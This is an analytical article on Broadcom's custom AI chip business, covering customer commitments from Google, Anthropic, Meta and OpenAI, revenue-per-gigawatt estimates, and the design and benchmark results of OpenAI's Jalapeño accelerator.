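A price of about $15 billion per gigawatt would fit most of what Tan has said. It is at the bottom of the range that Buchalter recalled. Tan's claim about costs seems to require a price below half of the $40 billion that Rasgon attributed to competitors, which would rule out $20 billion to $30 billion. At $15 billion, Broadcom would ship about 23 of the 30 gigawatts over two years, which is somewhat less than 30. On this reading, some of the gap comes from delayed gigawatts and some from rack equipment that Broadcom doesn't sell. This is a guess, and it can be right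 only if Tan's answer to Rakesh was wrong or referred to something other than Broadcom's chip revenue. It also implies that Broadcom will ship fewer than eight gigawatts in fiscal 2027, not the 10 it planned in June.

Revenue per gigawatt determines how much capacity customers could postpone before Broadcom misses its forecast. If each gigawatt brings in $20 billion, customers could postpone more than four of the 10 gigawatts planned for 2027 and Broadcom would still reach $115 billion. At $11.5 billion per gigawatt, Broadcom would need all 10 to reach that total.

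## How much do Google, Anthropic and Meta plan to buy?

Broadcom expects Anthropic to deploy 16 gigawatts of TPUs from 2026 through 2028, and Meta to deploy three gigawatts of its own accelerator. It has given only a dollar figure for Google, tens of billions a year. Two customers that Broadcom hasn't named had placed $6 billion of orders by June.

Customers have signed contracts for some of this, while the rest is Broadcom's reading of their plans. The amounts also changed during 2026, mostly upward:

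| Customer and chip | March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Ironwood, TPU 8i | Growth, no figure | "Very substantial" dollar commitment | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Long-term agreement, amount undisclosed |
| Anthropic, 2026: Ironwood | 1 GW | Over 1 GW | 1 GW | Deliveries under way |
| Anthropic, 2027: TPU 8i | Over 3 GW | 5 GW, beginning in 2027 | 5 GW | Agreement that depends on Anthropic's commercial success |
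| Anthropic, 2028: TPUs | No figure | No figure | A further 10 GW | Line of sight |
| Meta: MTIA | "Multiple gigawatts" in 2027 and beyond | 3 GW through 2028 | 3 GW through 2028 | 1 GW ordered, the rest expected |
| Two unnamed customers | Shipments to more than double in 2027 | $6 billion ordered | No figure | Purchase orders |

### Google

Google is Broadcom's oldest accelerator customer and probably has the firmest commitment. It buys Ironwood and the TPU 8i. Broadcom began production shipments of the 8i in the quarter that ended in early August and planned to reach high volume in the following quarter.

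Tan did not say in March how much Google planned to buy. According to CRN's *Broadcom CEO Explains $100B Chip Vision, Nvidia, VMware And Supply Chain Success* (2026), he told analysts that demand for the current TPU was strong and that he expected even stronger demand for the next generations in 2027 and beyond.

On April 6, Broadcom announced two agreements with Google, one to develop and supply future generations of TPUs and the other, a "supply assurance agreement", to supply networking and other components for Google's AI racks. Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a short notice to the US securities regulator, describes both and gives an end date of "up to 2031". Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google's custom AI chips* (2026) applied that date to both agreements. That is the natural reading, but Broadcom's wording could also mean that only the second agreement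 has an end date. The companies did not disclose the financial terms.

Investors can't tell from the agreement's end date how much Google has to buy. In June, Blayne Curtis, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, asked whether Google had promised to spend a fixed amount or to give Broadcom a share of its TPU business. Tan replied that Google had committed to spend a very substantial number of dollars, according to MarketBeat's transcript. He said Broadcom would like to win every TPU design but fully expected Google to use other suppliers too, because its needs were growing so fast. The agreement therefore seems to protect Broadcom's sales to Google but not its share of Google's TPU business. If Google needs far more TPUs than it planned, another supplier could get most of the extra work.

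Google's commitment may explain much of the roughly $120 billion rise in Broadcom's firm commitments between February and May. The total includes a new accelerator contract with a customer Broadcom did not name. Google is the best guess, because Tan described its commitment in dollars, while Anthropic's agreement from the same month has a large condition attached. If the contract accounted for the whole increase and ran evenly through 2031, it would be worth a little over $20 billion a year. But the revenue Broadcom expected to recognize within 12 months rose by about $34 billion, which suggests that either the contract starts with large deliveries or other orders make up part of the increase.

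In September, Tan said Broadcom planned to deliver "multi-tens of billions of dollars of TPUs annually" to Google over the next several years, presumably at least $20 billion a year. He expects OpenAI to be the second-largest accelerator customer in 2028, behind Anthropic, which implies that Google will buy less than OpenAI's roughly five gigawatts. At $11.5 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, Google would spend less than about $60 billion to $100 billion that year.

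Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked on the September call why Google wasn't taking more when it keeps saying it is short of supply. Tan talked about Anthropic and OpenAI instead. One possible reason Google isn't taking more is that it now has MediaTek as a second supplier, and there have been reports of a cut in its 2027 plans. Another is that Anthropic now gets many of its TPUs through Broadcom, so Google doesn't have to buy them first.

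### How Anthropic gets a Google chip

Anthropic first used TPUs as a customer of Google Cloud, Google's computing rental business. In October 2025 it announced a large increase in its TPU capacity there. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a further agreement, with both Google and Broadcom, for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPU capacity starting in 2027. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, called it the company's largest computing commitment so far.

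Anthropic will get the new capacity in two ways, which Google Cloud (2026) described as its own cloud services and "Google-built TPUs supplied through Broadcom". In the first, Broadcom sells the chips to Google, which installs them in its data centers and charges Anthropic to use them. In the second, someone other than Google buys the chips.

The first gigawatt shows how the Broadcom route can work. In June, Broadcom arranged for an investment partner to buy racks of its accelerators and lease them to a customer. Its quarterly report does not name the customer, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes the same kind of arrangement for more than a gigawatt of Anthropic's TPU systems. Anthropic also needs somewhere to put the racks, and Epoch AI reports that it has leased five data centers from the company Fluidstack. So Google designs the chip's architecture, Broadcom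 turns it into a product and sells it, investors own it, and Anthropic pays to use it. The April announcements leave out what Google earns from TPUs supplied this way.

Google benefits from sharing its TPU chips with Anthropic, even though Anthropic's Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. Google owns part of Anthropic and earns cloud revenue from it. Making more TPUs also spreads the cost of designing each generation over more chips.

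When Anthropic runs its models on TPUs in Google's cloud, Google buys those chips from Broadcom. Adding all of Anthropic's TPU capacity to all of Google's purchases would therefore count those chips twice and overstate Broadcom's sales.

### From three gigawatts to five, and then ten more

In March, Tan expected Anthropic to use one gigawatt of TPUs in 2026 and more than three in 2027. The April filing put the new capacity at about 3.5 gigawatts, starting in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* reports that this is in addition to the first gigawatt.

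In June, Tan told analysts that Broadcom had agreed in April to give Anthropic access to "another five gigawatts" beginning in 2027. This can't be a transcription error, because Constellation Research's *Broadcom sees Q3 revenue growth of 84%* quotes the same number. But Broadcom's own April filing gives the figure as 3.5 gigawatts.

Broadcom has not explained the difference. The companies may have enlarged the agreement after signing it, which would mean more business for Broadcom. Or Tan may have included capacity that Anthropic gets through Google Cloud, since Broadcom described the 3.5 gigawatts in the filing as only part of what Anthropic had committed to. In that case Broadcom would still supply the chips, but 1.5 of the five gigawatts would overlap with its sales to Google, so the higher figure might not mean more business.

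In September, Tan said he expected Anthropic to deploy the five gigawatts during 2027, rather than just begin that year, and all of it as TPU 8i. He also claimed "clear line of sight" to a further 10 gigawatts for 2028. He expects Anthropic to become Broadcom's largest accelerator customer in 2027 and remain so in 2028.

heise online's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs* estimates that 3.5 gigawatts would be enough for 3.5 million Ironwood chips, at about 1,000 watts each. At that rate, five gigawatts would be enough for five million. The true number will be lower, because newer chips use more power and other data center equipment also needs some.

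### How firm is Anthropic's commitment?

The first gigawatt is the firmest part, since deliveries are under way and the racks have a buyer.

The 2027 capacity is harder to classify. Anthropic has signed an agreement, and Broadcom described the capacity in its April filing as "committed by Anthropic". But Broadcom also warned that Anthropic's use of the expanded capacity "is dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". It did not define success or disclose whether Anthropic could cancel or postpone the capacity, or only use less of it, if business turned bad. When Broadcom filed the notice, the companies were still talking to "operational and financial partners", so they had not settled who would run or pay for all of the equipment.

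Anthropic's annualized revenue had by then passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. More than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year, twice as many as in February.

Still, the plans depend on much more growth. Tan estimated in September that an AI company could earn $30 billion a year from each gigawatt it deploys. At that rate, the six gigawatts planned by the end of 2027 would bring in $180 billion a year, six times Anthropic's annualized revenue in April. All 16 gigawatts would bring in $480 billion. Anthropic could probably afford the chips with less revenue, and it will use some of them for training and research, which don't earn money directly. It also has other chips to pay for. But even if Anthropic grows much faster than almost any other company, it could end up with far more capacity than it needs.

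The additional 10 gigawatts for 2028 are the least certain. Broadcom has secured supply for its total 2028 forecast, but Tan said only that the company has "line of sight" to Anthropic's part of the demand. He did not mention a 2028 figure for Anthropic in June.

Anthropic also trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs, and in the April announcement it called Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner". heise online reported that the new TPUs would run finished models while Amazon remained the main partner for training. That fits the 8i, which is mainly an inference chip, though Anthropic did not restrict the TPUs to inference. Using three kinds of chip lets Anthropic move some of its work to whichever is cheapest or easiest to get, which makes it more resilient but also a less dependable customer for any one supplier.

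In September, Arya also questioned how freely Anthropic and OpenAI could choose their own chips, since AI developers often depend on cloud companies for land, power and buildings, and some of those companies have financial ties to Nvidia. Tan conceded that both use outside cloud services for now, but said they wanted to control their own computing capacity and would eventually run their own data centers, as Google and Meta do. Tan thus largely agreed with Arya about the short term, which is what matters for the 2027 forecast.

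### Meta

Meta's accelerator is called MTIA, short for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator. Unlike Anthropic, Meta designs its chip with Broadcom for its own use.

Early in 2026, some analysts were concerned that MTIA's development had stalled (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Tan rejected this on the March call, saying the MTIA roadmap was "alive and well". He said Broadcom was already shipping MTIA chips and that the next generations would reach multiple gigawatts "in 2027 and beyond".

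Meta and Broadcom announced a partnership for several generations of MTIA in April. In June, Tan said that Broadcom expected to deploy three gigawatts under the partnership by the end of 2028. Meta had already ordered the first gigawatt, including networking parts, with deliveries to start in the second half of 2027. In September, Tan said Broadcom now had line of sight to the same three gigawatts and would deliver three generations of MTIA by the end of 2027.

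The order is good evidence that Meta has not abandoned the chip. The analysts may still have been right about a delay, since Tan's "multiple gigawatts in 2027 and beyond" turned out to mean one gigawatt that only begins to arrive late in 2027. Tan's claim in March that MTIA was already shipping is also hard to interpret, because in September he still expected production shipments of Meta's accelerator for inference and recommendation in the following quarter. The chips that shipped in March may have been an older generation.

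Meta probably contributes little to the $115 billion forecast for fiscal 2027. If deliveries of the one-gigawatt order start in July 2027, only four months of them fall within that fiscal year. If Tan meant the second half of the fiscal year, deliveries could start in May, but that would still leave only six months. Most of Meta's three gigawatts should therefore count toward fiscal 2028 or later. Meta matters more to the $230 billion forecast, but two of its three gigawatts were still only expected when Tan last gave details of the order.

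### The two unnamed customers

Broadcom's other two accelerator customers are much smaller. Tan forecast in March that their shipments would be strong in 2026 and more than double in 2027. In June, he said that shipments would begin late in 2026 and that the two had so far placed $6 billion in purchase orders.

He gave no figure for them in September, when he said four of Broadcom's six customers were "just simply going to be huge". The other two are evidently smaller, with $6 billion of orders, or about 5% of the fiscal 2027 forecast, and some of those chips may have shipped in fiscal 2026. At $11.5 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, the orders would cover about 0.3 to 0.5 gigawatts.

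These are actual orders, whereas Tan has not claimed to have orders for most of Anthropic's capacity. Broadcom's least important accelerator customers may therefore be among its more predictable.

### The risk of having six customers

Broadcom was already becoming more dependent on a few buyers before the largest deliveries began. Its five biggest end customers accounted for about 45% of revenue in the first half of fiscal 2026, up from 40% a year earlier. These customers may not all be AI companies, since Broadcom also sells many chips for phones. Broadcom also relies more on one distributor, which resells what it buys and so isn't another source of demand. Direct sales to that distributor rose from 29% of revenue to 42% over the same period.

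The concentration will increase if the forecast comes true. Broadcom expected about $13 billion from software and non-AI chips in the quarter that ended on November 1. If those businesses stayed at that level through fiscal 2027, $115 billion of AI sales would be almost 70% of the company's revenue. Some of those AI sales would be networking parts for other buyers, but most would depend on the six accelerator customers.

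Anthropic is the largest risk because it accounts for about half of the gigawatts in the customers' plans for both 2027 and 2028. If it postponed one gigawatt and nobody else took the chips, Broadcom would lose $11.5 billion to $20 billion of revenue, or 10% to 17% of its AI forecast for fiscal 2027. Broadcom also warns investors that important customers sometimes place large orders or delay them, and that the timing of AI deployments can magnify the effect on quarterly revenue.

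This is less dangerous than it looks, because Google could take TPUs that Anthropic didn't want, and Arya says Google needs more than it can get. But if demand for AI services fell in general, not just at Anthropic, Google would have less use for extra TPUs just when Broadcom needed to sell them.

Finding more customers wouldn't necessarily spread the risk either. In June, Edward Snyder, an analyst at Charter Equity Research, suggested that smaller companies might now use Broadcom's technology by renting TPUs in the cloud. Tan thought this was possible but unimportant. He said most businesses buy AI from the few companies that develop the leading models, so the demand for chips comes from those companies. A bank that bought accelerators directly, for instance, would have to write its own software for them. In September, Tan said he was glad to have only six customers to coordinate, because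 wafers, substrates, memory and power can each delay a customer's data center.

Tan mainly responds to worries about concentration by arguing that custom chips are strategic for these companies, while the GPUs they rent are optional. In March, he called the six collaborations "deep, strategic, and multiyear". A customer that abandoned its own accelerator would waste years of design and software work, whereas it can stop renting GPUs when the contract runs out. If it had to cut spending, it would presumably cut the rented GPUs first.

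Tan's argument is reasonable for Google, and for Meta, which is committed to several generations of MTIA. It is weaker for Anthropic, which didn't design the TPU and deliberately keeps its models running on other companies' chips too. Long leases may commit Anthropic to the capacity it has already taken, but they don't commit it to the next 10 gigawatts. The argument is also about which chips a customer would give up first, and a company in enough trouble could keep its custom accelerator but order half as many.

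## What is OpenAI's first custom chip, and when will it be deployed?

OpenAI's first custom chip is Jalapeño, an inference accelerator it designed with Broadcom's help. Broadcom shipped early chips in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI plans to deploy a limited number by the end of the year. The companies plan to deploy the chip in volume in 2027, installing 1.3 gigawatts as the first part of an agreement for 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029.

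### The 10-gigawatt agreement

OpenAI (2025) announced the agreement on October 13, 2025. OpenAI would design the accelerators, and Broadcom would help develop them and deploy them in racks connected by its Ethernet equipment. The first racks were due in OpenAI's facilities and its partners' data centers in the second half of 2026.

The 10-gigawatt agreement was not entirely firm. The companies already had contracts to develop and supply the accelerators, but for the racks they had signed only a term sheet, a usually nonbinding outline of a deal. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal involved no investment or shares, unlike OpenAI's deals with Nvidia and AMD. OpenAI was unprofitable, so it would have to find the money for the chips elsewhere.

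Broadcom's role may also have narrowed since then. In June 2026 Tan insisted that Broadcom sold only chips, and the electronics manufacturer Celestica now contributes the boards and racks.

### First shipments and volume deployment

In March 2026, Tan expected OpenAI to deploy its first chip in volume in 2027, at over one gigawatt. On June 3 he told analysts that Broadcom had delivered silicon and that production would start in late 2026. He also described 1.3 gigawatts for 2027 as a "contractual commitment", according to MarketBeat's transcript. Three weeks later OpenAI (2026) unveiled the chip, called Jalapeño, and reported that engineering samples were running its models in the lab.

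On Broadcom's September call, Tan listed Jalapeño among the chips shipped in the quarter that ended on August 2. These were probably early units, not the start of mass production. On the same call, Tan spoke of "production shipments" for Google's TPU 8i and Meta's accelerator, but said only that Broadcom had "shipped" Jalapeño. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an August 25 analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI would not have anything beyond engineering samples for some time. A revised version of the chip, about 25% more efficient, was still in the factory.

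OpenAI expects to have a limited number of Jalapeño systems in place in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). The company is collecting reliability data with data center partners through January. Its next goal is 100 megawatts, less than a tenth of what it plans for 2027.

Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually during 2027, with most of the output at the end of the year. That makes 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 look ambitious, because a chip that leaves the factory in December is unlikely to be running in a data center by New Year.

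The timing also matters for Broadcom's forecast, because fiscal 2027 ends on October 31. At $11.5 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts would bring in $15 billion to $26 billion. If half of the chips shipped in November and December, $7 billion to $13 billion of that would count toward fiscal 2028. Broadcom may have allowed for this in its $115 billion forecast, but it hasn't said how much of OpenAI's order the forecast includes.

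OpenAI also needs data center space for the chips. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its 'Jalapeño' AI Chips* describes negotiations over about 300 megawatts in a data center that OpenAI would lease from SB Energy, a company majority-owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank. That capacity would cover a little under a quarter of the 2027 deployment. The Decoder reported in June that Microsoft was expected to buy 40% of the chips.

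Jalapeño may not be sold to everyone, despite Microsoft's purchases. Roach (2026) reported in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI's internal use* that OpenAI expects to be busy meeting its own needs for a long time, though it hasn't ruled out a wider release. Microsoft would presumably use its share to run OpenAI's models.

### How the chip works

A language model handles a request in two main phases. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, called decode, they produce the answer token by token and spend much of their time reading memory. Some operators assign each phase to a separate group of chips, which works well if the mix of requests is steady. But if users suddenly send longer prompts, requests queue for the prefill chips while the decode chips sit idle.

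OpenAI chose to run both phases on the same chip and switch off the circuits each phase doesn't need. This also avoids moving the KV cache, the stored intermediate results that let a model continue an answer without reprocessing all the earlier text. With separate groups of chips for each phase, the first group has to send this cache across the network to the second before the answer can begin.

Most of the design is meant to keep data close to the circuits that use it. Each group of processor cores has its own nearby section of memory, and a dedicated network combines the cores' results. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from an annual chip conference, lists 216 gibibytes (about 232 gigabytes) of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. The chip can read 15.4 terabytes a second, nearly twice the rate of Google's TPU 8i. OpenAI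 acknowledges that actual output falls well short of what the memory speed alone would allow.

TSMC makes the chip on a 3-nanometer process, as TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* confirms. Shan and colleagues describe one compute die, about as large as chip-printing machines allow, and a smaller die for the external links. The compute die can perform 13.4 quadrillion four-bit operations a second, compared with 17.5 quadrillion for a similar-sized die in Nvidia's new Rubin GPU. But Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts, less than Rubin's 900 to 1,150 watts per compute die.

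A rack holds 128 accelerators. Six of Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switch chips connect them all to one another, and more switches and optical links can join 16 racks into one system of 2,048 accelerators. Each accelerator can send 600 gigabytes a second within its rack and 200 to the wider system.

A full rack and a neighboring rack of ordinary processors together draw about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per accelerator. At that rate, 1.3 gigawatts would power about a million Jalapeños, or somewhat fewer if that figure includes cooling.

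OpenAI says the design took nine months from the first detailed circuit descriptions to tape-out, and that its own AI models did part of the work. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024 to the tape-out in November 2025, which they still consider extremely fast. AI tools reduced the area of the chip's matrix-multiplying circuits by 10%, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex now writes much of the low-level software.

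Jalapeño isn't a very good example of the lesson Tan draws from it, that a chip optimized for one customer's models will outperform any GPU, because its design is fairly general. Shan and colleagues reject the idea that OpenAI specialized the chip for its own models, and OpenAI says the chip can run language models from across the industry. OpenAI reports that the chip's advantage grew on OpenAI's most advanced models, but it has published no figures for them. Jalapeño's results so far are better evidence for specializing in inference than for specializing in one company's models.

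### Test results against Grace Blackwell

OpenAI published the main results on August 25, 2026, in *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. It used InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The tests covered three AI models that anyone can download. OpenAI compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system (GB200) on the smallest model and with the newer Grace Blackwell Ultra (GB300) on the other two.

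| Model and Nvidia system | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt (Jalapeño / Nvidia) | Shortest time for a whole request | Fastest output for one user, in tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, GB200 | 85,448 / 44,960 | 1.03 s / 1.80 s | 1,459 / 535 |
| DeepSeek R1, GB300 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 1.65 s / 5.99 s | 700 / 169 |
| Kimi K2.5, GB300 | 18,195 / 11,862 | 1.56 s / 5.31 s | 694 / 182 |

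Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per kilowatt at peak as Nvidia's GB300 and completed a single request 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI also published much larger ratios, including one of 104 on DeepSeek R1. It measured these with both systems running at the highest speed per user that the GB300 could reach. At that speed the GB300 serves very few users at once, so most of its capacity goes unused. The ratio is accurate, but few operators would run a GB300 at that speed.

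Comparing the chips per kilowatt also favors Jalapeño more than comparing them per chip. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* puts the GB300 20% to 25% ahead in total output per package. OpenAI's figures imply that the GB300 leads by about 20% on DeepSeek R1 and 30% on Kimi K2.5, with twice Jalapeño's rated power. OpenAI has good reason to care more about output per kilowatt, since electricity limits how much computing it can install.

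OpenAI calculated performance per watt using each accelerator's rated power, which leaves out the power used by switches and host processors. Shan and colleagues instead counted all the electricity a system draws from the grid, and Jalapeño was still well ahead of Blackwell.

None of the results in the table uses speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference. A small, fast model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each correct prediction saves a pass through the large model. In a further test on DeepSeek R1, OpenAI used speculative decoding on the GB300 but not on Jalapeño. Jalapeño's lead shrank from 1.7 to 1.5 times in peak work per kilowatt, and from 3.6 to 2.2 times in speed.

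OpenAI supplied all the numbers. Analysts from SemiAnalysis watched InferenceX runs in OpenAI's lab and confirmed that the models' answers to a set of math problems were about as accurate as on Nvidia's chips, but they did not run the whole benchmark themselves. They also noted that the tests used single questions and older models. OpenAI designed Jalapeño especially for AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, but by then it had not published results on SemiAnalysis's benchmark for that kind of work.

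### Is Jalapeño as good as Vera Rubin?

Nvidia was already beginning to ship Vera Rubin, the successor to Grace Blackwell, in August. Vera Rubin is the fairer comparison for Jalapeño because both use HBM4 and OpenAI won't have Jalapeño in volume until 2027.

Tan told analysts, without giving figures, that Jalapeño was comparable to Vera Rubin on OpenAI's workloads. He mentioned this alongside OpenAI's results from the previous week, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't compare Jalapeño with Vera Rubin.

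In their own comparison, Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt than Vera Rubin, even though only Vera Rubin was using speculative decoding. The Jalapeño figures came from OpenAI. The Vera Rubin figures were July figures from the cloud company CoreWeave, and SemiAnalysis had not independently verified them.

This result can be consistent with another figure in the same analysis, that Vera Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the GB200, even though Jalapeño's peak lead over Blackwell was less than twofold, because the baselines differ. The 5.4 figure is based on the GB200's performance in 2025, when its software was new. OpenAI compared Jalapeño with Blackwell's results from July 2026, after Nvidia had had another year to improve the software. Vera Rubin and Jalapeño should both improve in the same way, so their order could easily change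 before OpenAI has a gigawatt of its chips running.

### What does "half the cost" include?

Tan also claimed in September that Jalapeño does all this "at half the cost of a GPU". He did not say which GPU he meant, or whether the cost was the purchase price or the cost of producing each token.

If he meant the purchase price, the answer depends on Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt, which is uncertain. Rasgon's estimate is well under half of the $40 billion for competitors, but most of the range Tan gave later on the call is not. The prices also may not cover the same equipment, because Nvidia sells much more of the complete system.

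OpenAI has to buy a lot besides Broadcom's chips. Every eight Jalapeños need a host computer with two AMD processors and its own memory, and OpenAI also pays for racks, cooling, buildings and its chip design team. If a gigawatt of Nvidia equipment costs $40 billion and the whole data center costs $50 billion, halving the price of the equipment would reduce the total by 40%, to $30 billion.

Cost per token is a better measure because a cheap chip doesn't save money if it does little work. Shan and colleagues estimated the total cost of ownership, which covers buying and running a system, and found that Jalapeño and Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, produced almost the same number of output tokens per dollar. On that evidence, Jalapeño doesn't yet halve the cost per token compared with Vera Rubin.

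It might do so once OpenAI adds speculative decoding, which Shan and colleagues say typically makes tokens three to five times cheaper. That seems optimistic for a busy system, since in OpenAI's DeepSeek test it raised the GB300's peak output per kilowatt by only about a tenth. Speculative decoding helps more when a system serves few users at high speed, because the chips then have spare arithmetic capacity to check the guessed tokens.

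Some of the saving comes from Broadcom taking a smaller profit margin than Nvidia, so OpenAI would pay less even for an equally good chip.

### The second and third chips

OpenAI and Broadcom are already working on two successors. The second-generation chip was approaching tape-out in September, and OpenAI is aiming for better performance per watt. The third is at an earlier stage and is meant to make very fast responses affordable.

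Tan expects OpenAI to deploy over five gigawatts of Jalapeño and the second chip in 2028, nearly four times the 1.3 gigawatts for 2027. The 2027 capacity is under contract, whereas he described the 2028 figure as "line of sight".

Jalapeño may have to supply most of the 2028 deployment. If Shan and colleagues are right about production, it will reach its highest output of 2027 about two years after tape-out. A second chip that taped out around the end of 2026 and took as long would not reach that stage until the end of 2028. It could well be faster, since OpenAI will already have the software and experience with the racks, but it would have to be much faster to supply half of that year's deployment.

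If both years go to plan, OpenAI will have deployed at least 6.3 gigawatts by the end of 2028, plus the small number of systems from 2026, leaving at most 3.7 of the 10 gigawatts for 2029. It would be strange for deployment to fall that year if demand is growing as quickly as Tan says, so the companies would probably finish early or enlarge the agreement. Even if OpenAI deployed only 2.5 gigawatts in 2028, it could still reach 10 by deploying 6.2 in 2029.

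Broadcom has less room for a Jalapeño delay than OpenAI, because it has forecast revenue for each year. At the same prices as before, five gigawatts would bring in $58 billion to $100 billion, at least a quarter of the $230 billion Broadcom forecasts for fiscal 2028. OpenAI could cover part of a delay with accelerators from Nvidia and others, which it plans to keep buying for both training and inference, but Broadcom would have to wait for the revenue.

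## Can AI companies make their own chips without Broadcom?

Some AI companies already make chips without Broadcom, though none works entirely alone. Amazon's engineers lead the design of its Trainium chips, and Google developed the TPU 8t with MediaTek. Google still buys most of its TPUs from Broadcom, but in November 2026 the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported that it had cut the number of Broadcom chips it planned to buy in 2027 by about a million and expected to buy more from MediaTek.

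### Tan's argument

On the March call, Tan explained why he wasn't worried about customer-owned tooling, in which a customer designs its own chips and hires outside firms to manufacture them.

He first argued that a company developing leading AI models competes with other labs, any of which can buy Nvidia's latest GPUs. If its own chip is merely good enough, it will fall behind Nvidia and the rival labs. So it needs the best chip available, which takes design talent, SerDes, packaging and networking that work together. A fast processor is of little use if the links between chips can't supply data fast enough.

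The customer must then manufacture the chip quickly and in large numbers, with a yield (the share of chips that work) high enough to keep it affordable. Tan argued that a chip that works in the lab is still far from being a finished product, asking, "Can you produce 100,000 of those chips quickly?" He expects customers to compete with Broadcom in this way eventually, but not "for many years".

Yield matters more as packages become more complicated. If each of the 11 dies and memory stacks in Broadcom's lead design has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, about 90% of the packages will work. At 97%, only 72% will, and the customer must build about 140,000 packages to get 100,000 good ones, instead of 112,000. (The percentages are invented, but the multiplication is why small improvements in assembly are worth so much.)

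Tan's first step is more convincing when electricity is scarce. Suppose Broadcom's chips would cost a customer $20 billion per gigawatt, and the customer saves 25% by leaving. For each gigawatt, it saves $5 billion once. If the new chip does 20% less work per watt, and Tan is right that a gigawatt can earn an AI company $30 billion a year, the customer loses up to $6 billion every year.

The second step of Tan's argument is weaker. The parts of a chip have to fit together, but they can come from different companies. MediaTek and Marvell, another American chip designer, have their own SerDes circuits, and TSMC also sells its packaging to Broadcom's competitors. Tan's argument therefore applies best to a customer that tries to do everything itself, and much less to one that hires a different specialist. Tan tends to treat the two as the same threat.

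He is probably right that customers will keep trying, because Broadcom is expensive. Broadcom kept about 67% of its semiconductor revenue as gross profit in the quarter that ended in early August. It presumably keeps less on accelerators, since it has to buy the memory. But even at 40%, a customer that spent $20 billion a year would give Broadcom $8 billion of gross profit, enough to pay for a very large design team. The customer couldn't save all of that, since another supplier would also want a profit and the customer would bear more of the cost of mistakes.

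AI may also shorten the "many years" Tan described. OpenAI's models have already done part of the design work on Jalapeño, though analog circuits such as SerDes are harder to automate.

### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon comes closest to customer-owned tooling. Its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, bought in 2015, designs its Trainium chips with help from Marvell and the Taiwanese firm Alchip on parts of the physical design. TSMC makes them.

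Amazon has passed Tan's test of 100,000 chips. In October 2025 it had nearly 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips running in a system built for Anthropic. Anthropic is also the best evidence that a leading lab can use something other than the best chip. It calls Amazon its main training partner, although Trainium competes mainly on price and is not the fastest accelerator. Trainium3, which Amazon launched in December 2025, reads its memory at 4.9 terabytes a second, a little over half the speed of the TPU 8i.

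Other AI companies might not be able to do the same. Amazon had been designing chips for its own data centers for years before Trainium, and it can spread the costs over a huge cloud business. It is also one of Anthropic's largest investors, so Anthropic didn't choose its chip for purely technical reasons.

Microsoft's experience is more favorable to Tan. Its first accelerator was Maia 100. The second, Maia 200, came out in January 2026, later than Microsoft had planned. It has 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and reads it at about 7 terabytes a second, which puts it between Trainium3 and the TPU 8i. Microsoft now wants outside customers for it, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. But even with plenty of money and its own accelerator, Microsoft is expected to buy 40% of OpenAI and Broadcom's Jalapeño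 chips. (It may simply want them for running OpenAI's models.)

Meta has stayed with Broadcom. IEEE ComSoc says their partnership runs until 2029. It also describes a series of MTIA chips, from the 300 for ranking and recommendation to the 500 for generating text, which Meta plans to deploy widely in late 2027.

Broadcom could lose some of this market and still grow quickly. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* predicts that shipments of custom AI chips (ASICs, or application-specific integrated circuits) will pass 15 million in 2028, more than those of data center GPUs. Counterpoint expects Google's share of custom AI chip shipments to fall to 52% in 2027, partly because the whole market is expanding.

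### Why Google brought in MediaTek

Google has been trying for years to reduce what it pays Broadcom. In September 2023, The Information reported that Google was considering making TPUs without Broadcom by 2027, after months of price talks had reached a stalemate. According to The Decoder's account of that report, the change could save Google billions of dollars a year. Google had already begun replacing Broadcom with Marvell as the supplier of another chip, which connects servers to the data center network, after Broadcom raised its prices by as much as 30%.

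Google called Broadcom "an excellent partner" and told Reuters that "we see no change in our engagement", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reaffirms Broadcom chip partnership* (2023). Broadcom's shares had fallen more than 4% that morning and recovered about half the loss after the statement.

Both the report and the denial were partly right. In April 2026, Google signed a new long-term agreement with Broadcom and announced the 8t, the first TPU it had developed with MediaTek.

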